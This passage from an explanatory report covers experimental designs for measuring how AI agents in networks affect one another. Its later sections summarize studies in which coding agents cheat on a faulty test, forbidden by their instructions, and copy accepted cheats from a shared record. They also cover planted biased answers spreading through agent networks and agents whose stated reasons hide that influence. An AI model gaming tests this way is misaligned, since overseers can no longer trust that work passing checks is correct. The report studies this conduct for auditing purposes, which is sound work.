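The loss of precision depends on what the members of a cluster have in common. Suppose the ring consists of ten teams of 30 consecutive agents. Each team has its own project, and harder projects cause more errors, so the errors of any two agents on the same team have a correlation of 0.1. The last column below gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error into a typical distance from the true 0.50.

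| Agents per cluster | Clusters | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Clusters of ten do best here. Clusters of 30 have almost no bias, but the result can shift if a few hard projects happen to land in one arm. An analyst who treated the 300 agents in the last row as independent would report a standard error of about 0.05, half the true figure. If the projects were all equally hard, large clusters would reduce precision very little.

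Eckles and colleagues also simulated networks of 1,000 people who responded to what their contacts had done in the previous round. Clustering cut the typical error by about 40% when contacts influenced one another fairly strongly and people's contacts mostly knew each other. It helped less, and sometimes hurt, when influence was weak or fewer contacts knew each other. They also tried counting only people who shared a treatment with at least three quarters of their contacts. This reduced the bias further but often added so much noise that the simple difference was more accurate. When each person was assigned independently and influence was weak, the typical error was nearly five times that of the simple difference.

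### Separating an agent's own effect from its neighbours'

In a cluster experiment nearly every treated agent has treated neighbours, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage comes from an agent's own model. The two-stage trials for which Hudgens and Halloran defined their effects can show this. Their design is also called a randomized saturation design, because a cluster's saturation is the share of its members that gets the treatment. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) points out that cluster randomization is the extreme case, in which every saturation is 0% or 100%.

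Suppose a coin flip sets each of the ten teams in the ring to a saturation of 25% or 75%. Comparing treated with untreated agents on the same team gives the direct effect, 0.20. Comparing untreated agents on 75% teams with those on 25% teams estimates the spillover. The estimate averages 0.145, slightly below the true 0.15, because the agents at each end of a team also read an agent on the next team.

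The small shortfall comes from a violation of *partial interference*, the assumption that influence stays inside a cluster. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) found convincing evidence of spillovers from a large programme to improve attendance. It relied on partial interference and on a stronger assumption, that only the number of treated members matters, not which ones. A team with a planner would violate the stronger assumption, because giving the planner a worse model would affect the team differently from giving one to a worker.

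*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that an experimenter can identify spillovers without two-stage randomization, using any design that gives every possible assignment some chance of occurring. But that chance may be tiny. If a separate fair coin flip decided whether each agent on a team of 30 was treated, only about one team in 400 would have a quarter or fewer of its members treated. Two-stage randomization makes such teams common enough to study because the experimenter chooses the saturations in advance.

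Eckles and colleagues suggest a simple variant called hole punching. The experimenter assigns whole clusters to treatment or control, then switches a few randomly chosen members to the opposite condition. When a treated agent is surrounded by untreated ones, the effect measured on it is almost entirely the direct effect of its own treatment.

### Alternating the treatment over time

A switchback design randomly assigns the whole network to treatment or control in each period. It needs no clusters, so it also works when every agent can reach every other. But each period provides only one assignment, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that the estimates therefore tend to have large variances.

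The other main difficulty is carry-over, which *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes as interference across time instead of across users. Agents carry information from one period to the next in their memories and in the files they write. If workers build today on code that the cheaper model wrote yesterday, some of today's errors result from yesterday's treatment.

Suppose the ring's error rate would settle at 0.60 with the cheaper model and 0.10 without it, and that after each switch the error rate moves half the remaining distance to its new level every hour. With one-hour periods, the average difference between treated and untreated periods is 0.25. With eight-hour periods it is 0.44, and discarding the first four hours of each period raises it to 0.49.

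*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows how much this discarding, or "burn-in", can help when the influence of the past decays exponentially. Without burn-in, the error of the standard estimate shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the number of periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods. A suitable burn-in reduces this to a little over four times as many.

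The effects of written work may not fade like this. A faulty function in a shared codebase may cause errors until somebody repairs it. Language models keep no memory of their own between calls. In a simulated social network of 20,000 agents, Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, had to give each agent a summary of its earlier activity every time it logged in. An experimenter who controls these summaries and the shared files can restore both to their original state at each switch. Doing so removes the carry-over inside the system, but it also removes any damage that would have built up over several periods, and the company may most need to know about that damage.

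Burn-in can also mislead when one side of an interaction adapts to the other. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that people use to draft emails. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on only 30%. The new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it difficult requests in the second round, so its success rate in that round is 72%, against 83% for the old model. Discarding the first round as burn-in would make the better model look even worse.

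A planner that gives harder tasks to workers who did well last time could produce the same reversal in a team of agents. Li recommends reporting the mix of tasks alongside the success rate on each type. Li also finds, in a simple linear model, that running an experiment longer doesn't always make it more precise. If each side reacts strongly enough to the other, small early differences grow, and the variance rises with every round.

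### Testing whether agents affect one another at all

An experimenter may first want to check for interference, meaning that one agent's treatment affects another agent's outcome. The standard test that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations is a randomization test. If the treatment had no effect on any agent, every outcome would have been the same under any random assignment. The analyst can therefore recompute the result under thousands of simulated assignments and see how unusual the real one is.

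This reasoning must change when the hypothesis is only that *neighbours'* treatments don't matter. An agent's own treatment might still matter, so the analyst doesn't know what its outcome would have been under the other treatment. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, solve this with what they call an artificial experiment. As *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains, the analyst holds some units' treatments fixed and re-randomizes only the others'. If neighbours' treatments have no effect, the outcomes of the units held fixed stay the same in every re-randomization.

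In the ring, the analyst could hold every third agent fixed, which gives 100 agents with no shared neighbours. The test statistic could be how steeply their error rate rises with the number of treated neighbours. The true rise is 0.15 per neighbour, which is large, but a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about six times in ten. Failing to find interference among a few hundred agents is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

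According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), the same approach can also test whether the treatment of a neighbour's neighbour matters, and whether a sparser version of the network captures all the influence that matters. An auditor could use the second test to check whether a channel missing from the communication graph, such as a rarely used shared folder, needs to be added.

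### When everything connects to everything

Cluster designs work only if few links cross between clusters. In *Journey to the Centre of Cluster*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided a Facebook network into clusters with a standard algorithm and found that only 8% of users had all their contacts inside their own cluster. Many of the others had contacts across many clusters. If a fair coin flip decides each cluster's assignment, a user whose neighbourhood touches ten clusters gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such users can dominate the estimate.

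Averaging over only the 8% avoids these weights, but those users may be unusual. On a social platform with around a billion users, Chen and colleagues found that users in the interior of clusters differed from the rest in activity and demographics. They corrected for this with a model, trained on the whole network, that predicts how everyone would respond. This worked well in their simulations, but the estimate then depends partly on how good the predictions are.

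A single shared record is a harder case, because every agent that reads it is a neighbour of every agent that writes to it. Suppose the ring's total spillover of 0.30 came equally from all 299 other agents instead of from two neighbours. By the rule that Eckles and colleagues prove, clusters of 30 would give an average estimate of 0.20 + 0.30 × 29/299, or about 0.23, compared with 0.49 in the ring. Even splitting the network in half would give only 0.35.

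Giving each cluster its own copy of the record would stop the spillover between clusters, but a record that 30 agents write differs from one that 300 agents write. The alternative is to copy the whole system and run some copies with the treatment and some without. For the ring with its ten projects, one treated copy and one untreated copy, each with freshly drawn projects, would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 0.07. This matches the precision of the best cluster design but requires twice as many agents.

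One pair of copies isn't enough to show how much whole networks vary, and agents that imitate each other may reach quite different results from the same start. Zheng and colleagues compared whole runs by calculating their test statistic for every possible assignment of the condition labels to the runs. With three runs per condition there are only 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, however large the effect. With four runs per condition, the minimum is about 0.03.

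Duplicating a large system takes a lot of computation and is rarely exact. Shirani and Bayati simulated a Facebook experiment on voter turnout, and five repetitions took about 19,200 hours of processor time and more than three million language model calls. As in the original experiment, messages that showed which friends intended to vote raised turnout more than plain reminders did, but the sizes of the effects differed. Shirani and Bayati think the sizes probably differed because the simulated voters had no offline lives. An auditor who copies a company's agents exactly still needs a substitute for its customers, and may face the same problem.

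### When the graph changes or is hidden

The designs so far assume a fixed communication graph, but real agents start and stop contacting one another during a run. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by dividing the experiment into blocks of time. At the start of each block, the experimenter forms new clusters from the current graph and randomly assigns each one a treatment. An observation counts only if the agent and every agent it was connected to over the last few periods had the same treatment. Ignoring earlier periods adds a bias that shrinks exponentially with the number of periods included, and precision improves with both more agents and more time.

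The proof assumes that the influence of the past fades quickly and that the graph changes independently of the treatment. The second assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Suppose agents with the cheaper model ask the reviewer for help whenever they find a bug. An analyst who draws the graph from messages sent will find that the agents in contact with the reviewer make the most errors, and may conclude that the reviewer spreads errors. It is safer to draw the graph from permissions to read other agents' output, which the experimenter can fix beforehand. Any extra messages the treatment causes are then part of its effect. If the clusters are closed groups, the total effect will include the effect of any links that form inside them.

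Sometimes nobody can observe the links. *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026) proposes a method for learning them during the experiment while also improving the choice of whom to treat. Shirani and Bayati's method, described earlier, uses changes in outcomes between rounds to project the outcomes of treating everyone, without needing to recover the links. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026) compares one version of it with methods that use the network.

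In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati extend that version to online platforms that can't tell which accounts belong to people and which to AI agents. They estimate how much *people's* outcomes would change on average if every account had the treatment instead of none. They assume that each account comes with a probability of being human, for example from a bot detector. A guess about a single account may be wrong, but the average probability in a large subgroup gives the share of people quite accurately.

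They then divide the accounts into subgroups with different shares of people and different amounts of treatment, and fit one equation to all of them:

average outcome of subgroup = baseline + direct effect × share of subgroup treated + aπ + bν + cπν

Here π is the share of all accounts treated in the current round, and ν is the average outcome of all accounts in the previous round. The baseline and the direct effect are each an average of one value for people and one for AI agents, weighted by their shares of the subgroup. The equation then has seven unknown numbers. After estimating them, the researchers run the equation forward twice, once with everybody treated and once with nobody treated, and compare the projected outcomes for people.

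The assumptions are strong. The model draws the strength of each account's influence on every other account from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and variance shrink as the population grows, and the proofs apply in the limit of an infinite population. The influence on an account must therefore consist of many small contributions, which rules out networks where hundreds of workers read one planner's output. The last three terms in the equation are also the same for every subgroup, so people and AI agents can differ in how they respond to their own treatment but not in how they respond to everyone else's.

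The researchers tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts, half "people" and half bots. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the "people" instructed to be optimistic and the bots to be cynical. The treatment replaced one of the four discussions in an account's feed with a couple's success story, and the outcome was how many of the four the account replied to or liked. The share of accounts treated rose from 20% to 50% to 80% over 12 rounds.

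The researchers also ran the forum with everyone treated and with no one treated, which let them measure the true effects. The stories raised engagement by 0.505 discussions among the "people" and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, so the overall average effect was only 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates near zero, even when they used only the accounts that were probably human. With a detector that misclassified about 2% of accounts, the new method's estimates of the effect on people were off by an average of 0.037 per round. With a better detector, which misclassified about 1%, the method did worse in the final round, with an error of −0.159.

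This result is a useful warning that an average effect near zero can hide two large, opposite effects. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a real platform, because the participants were language models and their instructions made the two groups react in opposite ways.

### Auditing a deployment of several hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 400 agents and wants to know what would happen if it switched them all to a cheaper model. An auditor could proceed as follows.

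1. Choose the estimand and write it down in full, including the treatment, the alternative, the time allowed and whose outcomes count. "The change in the share of invoices with errors after two weeks if all 400 agents switch" is specific enough. Record the difficulty of the tasks as well, in case the new model changes which tasks agents receive.
2. Map every channel through which one agent can affect another. These include messages, shared files, long-term memories, common tools and common supervisors. Work from permissions, and use a randomization test if an omitted channel might matter.
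3. Form trial clusters and count the links that cross between them. If there are few, randomize clusters. If there are many, as with a shared record, duplicate the whole system. If that isn't possible, use a switchback and reset the agents' memories and files at each switch.
4. Decide how many clusters, copies or periods to use before starting. A small pilot can show how similar the members of a cluster are, and *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning two-stage experiments. Four units per condition is the bare minimum for an exact test at the 5% level, and a moderate effect will need many more.
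5. Randomize, using two or more saturations if the company also wants to know about spillovers. Avoid other changes to the system during the test, because *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* identifies simultaneous interventions as a second source of bias alongside carry-over.
6. Analyse the results at the level of randomization. If the coin decided the treatment of a cluster, calculate one average per cluster and compare those averages. If it decided the treatment of a whole copy, each copy supplies one number.

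Such an audit cannot explain a past incident. Suppose it shows that the cheaper model causes more errors, but the company switches anyway and sends a customer a wrong invoice. As in the trial of careful and careless workers, the average effect alone doesn't show whether the switch caused this error. Even if the switch did cause it, every agent changed at once. The agent that wrote the invoice may have made the mistake itself or copied it from a neighbour, and the experiment provides no evidence about which happened.

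## Experiments on whether agents change one another's behaviour

Most experiments on influence between AI agents control what a single agent reads, which takes far fewer resources than giving hundreds of agents a new model. The experimenter plants or edits a message, a file or a record, shows it to some agents but not others, and compares what they do next. The exposure itself is the treatment, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess an exposure mapping.

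### An accepted cheat in the shared record

Vaid's 17 experiments on cheating mostly work this way. Vaid preregistered the experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, by fixing each design and analysis in writing beforehand. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input, and were honest if they submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault.

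Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

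These two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from live teammates, so agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Agents presumably cheat more on some problems than on others, and an agent working on one of those problems is more likely both to cheat and to have a teammate who already has. A later experiment removed this bias by planting the record of a cheat.

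| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points, not 90. That is still a very large effect.

The high starting rate of 44% probably comes from one sentence in the instructions telling agents that the record would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, single agents who read this sentence and had an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents who had an empty record but did not read the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. How much a teammate's cheating raises an agent's cheating rate therefore depends on what else the agent has read.

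Whether an agent copies another's cheating also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But this result doesn't support a general ranking of developers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models code from agents that had learned to cheat during training. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat most of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. An auditor therefore has to test the specific model in a setting like the one where it will work.

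### What makes agents copy

Vaid also kept the cheating code the same and changed only the text around it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents copied it. This fell to 68% when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway.

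The record seems to influence agents in two ways. Agents treat the word "accepted" as permission, which is why changing it changes their behaviour. The code also shows them how to pass a test that no correct solution passes, which would explain why so many copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. This matters for responsibility because the permission came from an automated check, not from the teammate who cheated. Whoever designed that check contributed to the copying.

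How often agents copied a planted cheat depended heavily on who had written it. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats written by other agents, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Anyone who had tested only the experimenters' cheats would have concluded that agents rarely influence each other in this way.

An accepted cheat can still influence agents when it is no longer in the record. Some agents solved a second problem in the same conversation as the first, but with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore carried over through the conversation, not the notes, and an investigator who examined only the second problem's record would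 find nothing to explain the cheating.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early. In one experiment with an unmarked cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 of 80 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 of 80 after two. But once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

### One planted cheater among 256 agents

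Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether a cheat would spread further. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. In the clustered networks, the agents formed a grid in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. Vaid reshuffled the links to make the random networks. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings about the faulty test.

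Vaid set the network type and the warnings, so differences between those conditions are experimental results. By the fourth round after the cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating in the silent networks and 12% in the networks with warnings. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size.

These percentages rest on fewer observations than they seem to. The agent counts Vaid reports imply that four silent networks and four with warnings worked on one programming problem, and that the other four networks worked on a second. All 3,055 submissions on the second problem followed the rule, so the finding that a cheat spreads through a large network comes from a single problem.

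Vaid also reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiment assigned a cheating neighbour only to agents next to the planted agent, so this gap reflects other factors as well as influence. Warnings, for instance, make both an agent and its neighbours less likely to cheat. If agents never influenced each other, and each cheated with probability 12% in half of the networks and 30% in the other half, pooling the networks would still give a cheating rate of 23% among agents with at least one cheater among six neighbours, and 16% among the rest.

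That is only a small part of the gap, but repeated cheating could add to it. An agent may start cheating on its own, lead a neighbour to copy it, and then cheat again. It now counts as a cheater with a cheating neighbour, even though it was the one that influenced the neighbour.

The planted agent did not start all the cheating. In the first round after its cheat appeared, only its six neighbours could have seen it, yet 11% of agents in the silent networks cheated. That is about 21 per network, of whom at least 15 had seen no cheat. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail led some agents to cheat. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty.

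Distance also limits what the planted agent can have caused. In the clustered networks, 3r(r + 1) agents lie within r steps of any agent. A cheat can spread one step per round, so it can reach 6 agents after one round and 60 after four. If the planted honest agents were spread evenly, about 45 of those 60 were free to choose. About 50 agents in each silent clustered network were cheating after four rounds, so some must have started independently even if all 45 copied.

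Every network contained a planted cheater, so the results do not show how much cheating there would have been without one.

### Counting runs instead of agents

The comparison between silent networks and networks with warnings involves 764 agents on each side, but only four networks. The agents in a network read one another's work, so one early act of cheating can affect many of them, and it might not happen in a repeat run.

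Zheng and colleagues designed their study of identical copies, described earlier, to address this problem. In each of two scenarios, they did eight runs with conversation and five without, and compared the runs' average shifts on the personality questionnaire. The differences were 0.917 and 0.912 points, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

Thirteen runs can be labelled by condition in 1,287 ways, compared with 20 when there are three runs per condition. In the first scenario, the true labelling gave a larger difference than any other (p = 0.0008). In the second, about five labellings gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.0039). The difference remained when the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness in the model's answers switched off.

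The shift is real, but other agents may have had little to do with it. Copies that talked shifted more than copies that wrote alone, by 0.230 points in the first scenario (95% interval −0.028 to 0.484) and 0.200 points in the second (95% interval −0.100 to 0.514). Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects of about half a point, so the experiment doesn't show that conversation is harmless.

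Statisticians often measure the cost of ignoring Zheng and colleagues' advice, and counting agents instead of runs, with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents per run and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents. The highest correlation in the study was 0.129, which gives a design effect of 1.9 with eight agents per run, so 40 agents were equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

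Oddly, that correlation came from the copies that had not talked. Among those that had, it was −0.079 in one scenario and 0.034 in the other, so the measured dependence was slight. The agents' shared history is a stronger reason for counting runs than these numbers are. But even a slight correlation matters in a large network. With 256 agents and a correlation of 0.03, the design effect is about 8.7, so the network provides about as much information as 30 independent agents.

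### When one run changes the next

Counting runs solves the problem only if the runs are separate. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, show how supposedly separate runs can interfere with one another. They replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without a model, so that only the test's handling of timing and storage could vary.

In each pair of runs, run A asked a service to write a value and then ended. Run B began with a fresh task and set the same value to its own starting figure. If A's write arrived late, it replaced B's value, and the test scored B as a failure. When both runs shared the service's storage, A changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs with a delayed write. A changed no results in the 200 pairs where each run had its own storage, or in the 200 where the experimenters waited for A's write to finish and then checked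 that they had restored the starting value.

The researchers chose the delays, so 150 in 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a real case in which agents in later test runs found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left.

Delay can also make a run's own result wrong. A had 50 successes in 200 when scored as soon as it ended, but 200 when scored after the write finished. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore distinguish two requirements. A result is final when no later event can change it, and runs are separate when none can change another's conditions or outcome. Waiting for A's write makes A's result final but can leave the value in place for B to find.

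Shared state also distorts measures of reliability. The benchmark τ-bench estimates the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several independent attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time, two independent attempts will both succeed a quarter of the time. But if the first attempt leaves behind state that determines whether the second succeeds, both may succeed half the time, and the agent will look more reliable than it is.

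Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench. Eight fully document how they reset or deliberately preserve their environment, and two do so in part. Six do not document what happens to operations still unfinished when a run ends. Only three give full evidence for counting runs separately, and the other seven give partial evidence. One person did all the coding, and the ten are not a random sample, so the review shows only that these gaps exist in well-known benchmarks.

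Attribution can go wrong because the agent responsible for a failure may not appear in the failed run. In the replay, B's tool calls were correct, and the fault came from a run that had already ended.

### Replacing a message

An experiment that compares a message with no message cannot show which property of the message mattered. The receiver may have used its content, or may simply have reacted to having more to read. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these possibilities for *latent* messages, which pass on a model's internal numbers instead of text. In their experiment, the receiving agent answered each question under four conditions:

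- with no message
- with the message the sender had produced for that question
- with a message the sender had produced for a different question
- with a message the receiver had produced for itself, using the same amount of computation.

On a set of school arithmetic problems, the sender's message lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 1.00 percentage point. The net change was small because the message's relevant content undid most of the harm done by receiving a message at all. A message about a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message raised accuracy by 5.17 points. The receiver's own message worked about as well as the sender's, so there was no clear sign that a second agent added anything.

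On competition mathematics, the sender's message raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different question raised it by 8.33 points, more than half as much, so crediting the sender with the whole gain would include help that an irrelevant message also provided. The experiments were small, with 40 to 100 questions each, and the two arithmetic effects changed direction with the larger Qwen3-8B.

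An agent's response to a message can also depend on who appears to have written it. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), most of a peer's influence comes from its reasoning, but labelling the same text as the receiver's own changes its effect. In Vaid's experiments, all 84 agents copied a cheat that the record credited to a teammate, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

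### Where in the network the message enters

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced answers at chosen points in networks of five identical agents. The agents made yes-or-no predictions about people, for example whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The planted answer was always "yes" for men and "no" for women, and it came with a crudely sexist reason. The researchers ran each network with and without the planted answers, using the same random seeds, and counted how many later decisions changed.

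With the model Qwen3-8B, an agent's influence depended heavily on its position in the network. In a chain, where each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, planting an answer at the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. In a star, where four outer agents communicate only with a central one, planting answers at the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, but planting them at up to three outer agents changed almost none of the central agent's decisions. When all five agents could see one another's answers, decisions changed little until the researchers had replaced the answers of four agents.

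These differences may have causes other than the shape of the network. A planted answer is the only message the next agent in a chain receives, but it is one of four that each agent receives in the fully connected network. Agents in the fully connected network had also made their own decisions before reading the others'. A fairer comparison of shapes would give each agent the same proportion of planted messages.

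The study used two controls. The first was to compare two ordinary runs with nothing planted. Some models changed many decisions between these runs, so only changes beyond that level count as an effect. The second was to plant random answers. These also changed many of Qwen3-8B's decisions but did not push them in the direction of the bias, so an agent can change its neighbours' decisions without persuading them. One Gemma model moved away from the bias when the agents worked in sequence.

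The agents' written reasons did not reliably show this influence. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected the sexist argument but still changed their decision to match it, now treating a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence. A search of the logs for sexist language would have missed these cases.

Adding links between agents can let a false claim mislead more of them simply by exposing more of them to it. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim with one of six copies of grok-4.3. That agent misled an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours when it had two, four and five respectively. This was a third of its neighbours in each case, so agents with more neighbours were no more persuasive to each one. But the average indirect effect, which counts all the other agents, was two and a half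 times as large with five neighbours as with two.

The effect per neighbour isn't always constant, though exposure mappings are simpler if it is. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small Mistral model whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The chance that it would was at most 1% when 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An exposure mapping that recorded only the proportion of contacts who had shared the post would treat these two situations as the same. Predictions of how far a post would spread through 1,000 such agents matched the simulations closely only when they included the number of contacts.

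This suggests that auditors can measure an AI agent's response to each exposure directly by asking it the same question hundreds of times, whereas a vaccine researcher has to assume that some exposures are equivalent. The method worked here partly because the agents had no memory, so their responses depended only on the post and the two numbers they were shown.

### Where the effects were small or absent

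*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports that the pattern of links between agents had almost no influence on what large simulated groups ended up believing. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after receiving a peer's confidence, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final result, which depended on each model's own tendency to drift and on the wording of the messages. Simulated populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims regardless of the network's structure.

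This need not contradict the results on planted answers. Dhayalkar studied where a population ends up after many exchanges, while Chataigner and colleagues studied the first few steps after one answer was planted. A model's own drift can accumulate until it outweighs the starting point. The pattern of links may therefore do little to predict a population's final opinion but still be essential for tracing a particular message.

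*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026), a preregistered study of social media feeds, also found weak effects. In each of 448 trials, 12 agents posted about a policy question over six rounds. In some trials the agents saw only the topic, and in others they also saw the posts their peers had liked most. Seeing the posts had a tiny but statistically clear effect on the agents' final wording, making it more similar by 0.008 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1 in the main set of models and by 0.011 in a set of larger ones.

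The researchers mainly tested whether four accounts pushing an opinion would persuade agents more than one account. Coordinated campaigns usually also reach more people, so the researchers fixed the number of hostile posts that each agent saw. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), four accounts moved opinions 0.057 further than one in the main set (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125), but 0.040 less in the larger models (−0.113 to 0.035).

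These intervals are narrow enough to show that, for these models and topics, any average advantage of spreading the same number of posts over four accounts is probably no more than an eighth of a point. The analysis compared complete trials that shared a model, topic and random seed, which gave 112 units in all, rather than treating tens of thousands of posts as independent evidence.

### From a measured effect to a single cheat

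Experiments like these can show whether an exposure changes behaviour, by how much, and in which models, but not how often this happens in deployment. Vaid chose problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, while Chataigner and colleagues wrote the biased answers themselves. To estimate how often working agents meet faulty tests or produce biased answers unprompted, researchers need to observe real systems, such as the Google DeepMind research swarm in which agents cheated without anyone planting an example.

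As with the careless worker, the results put bounds on the chance that an exposure caused a particular failure. Suppose a gpt-5.6-luna agent cheats after seeing one accepted cheat, in a team like those in Vaid's planted-record experiment. Of every 100 agents that see one accepted cheat, 96 cheat, and 44 would have cheated without seeing it. The teammate's cheat therefore caused at least 52 of the 96 to cheat, and at most 56, because only 56 of the 100 would have stayed honest without it. The chance that it caused this agent to cheat is between 54% and 58%. The same calculation gives wider ranges for the other models.

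| Model | Cheat without seeing one | Cheat after seeing one | Chance that the teammate's cheat was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54–58% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71–100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90–100% |

The model that cheats most often after seeing a teammate cheat gives the weakest evidence that the teammate caused the cheating, because it would often have cheated anyway. These ranges ignore sampling error, and each percentage is based on 78 agents. The ranges apply only to an agent about which nothing else is known.

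They also assume a single cheating teammate. If two teammates had cheated, removing one cheat from the record would leave the other, and one cheat is enough to make 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheat. In most of these cases, neither teammate's cheat would be a but-for cause, even when the agent would have stayed honest if both teammates had been honest.

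## Rules for dividing one outcome among several agents

The but-for test works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as with the two cheating teammates. Several formal rules are meant to handle such cases better, and they are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work through completely.

A and B are research agents contributing to a report, and C is the agent that edits it. A and B independently supply the same false figure for a country's exports, and either one would have been enough to put it in the draft. C's job is to check every figure against the official statistics, which would have exposed the mistake, but C doesn't check. The report goes out with the wrong figure. In short:

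published error = (A supplies the false figure or B supplies it) and C fails to check

Investigators rarely know such a formula in advance and may have to estimate it by re-running the agents. Here everyone knows it, so any disagreement comes from the rules of attribution.

### But-for causes and actual causes

The but-for test changes one agent's action at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

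| Change | Published figure |
|---|---|
| A doesn't supply the false figure | Still wrong, because B supplied it |
| B doesn't supply the false figure | Still wrong, because A supplied it |
| C checks | Right |

Only C passes the test, so the scores for A, B and C are (0, 0, 1). These scores correctly identify C as the only agent that could have prevented the error alone. But they are a poor account of how the figure got into the report, because they imply that neither researcher had anything to do with it.

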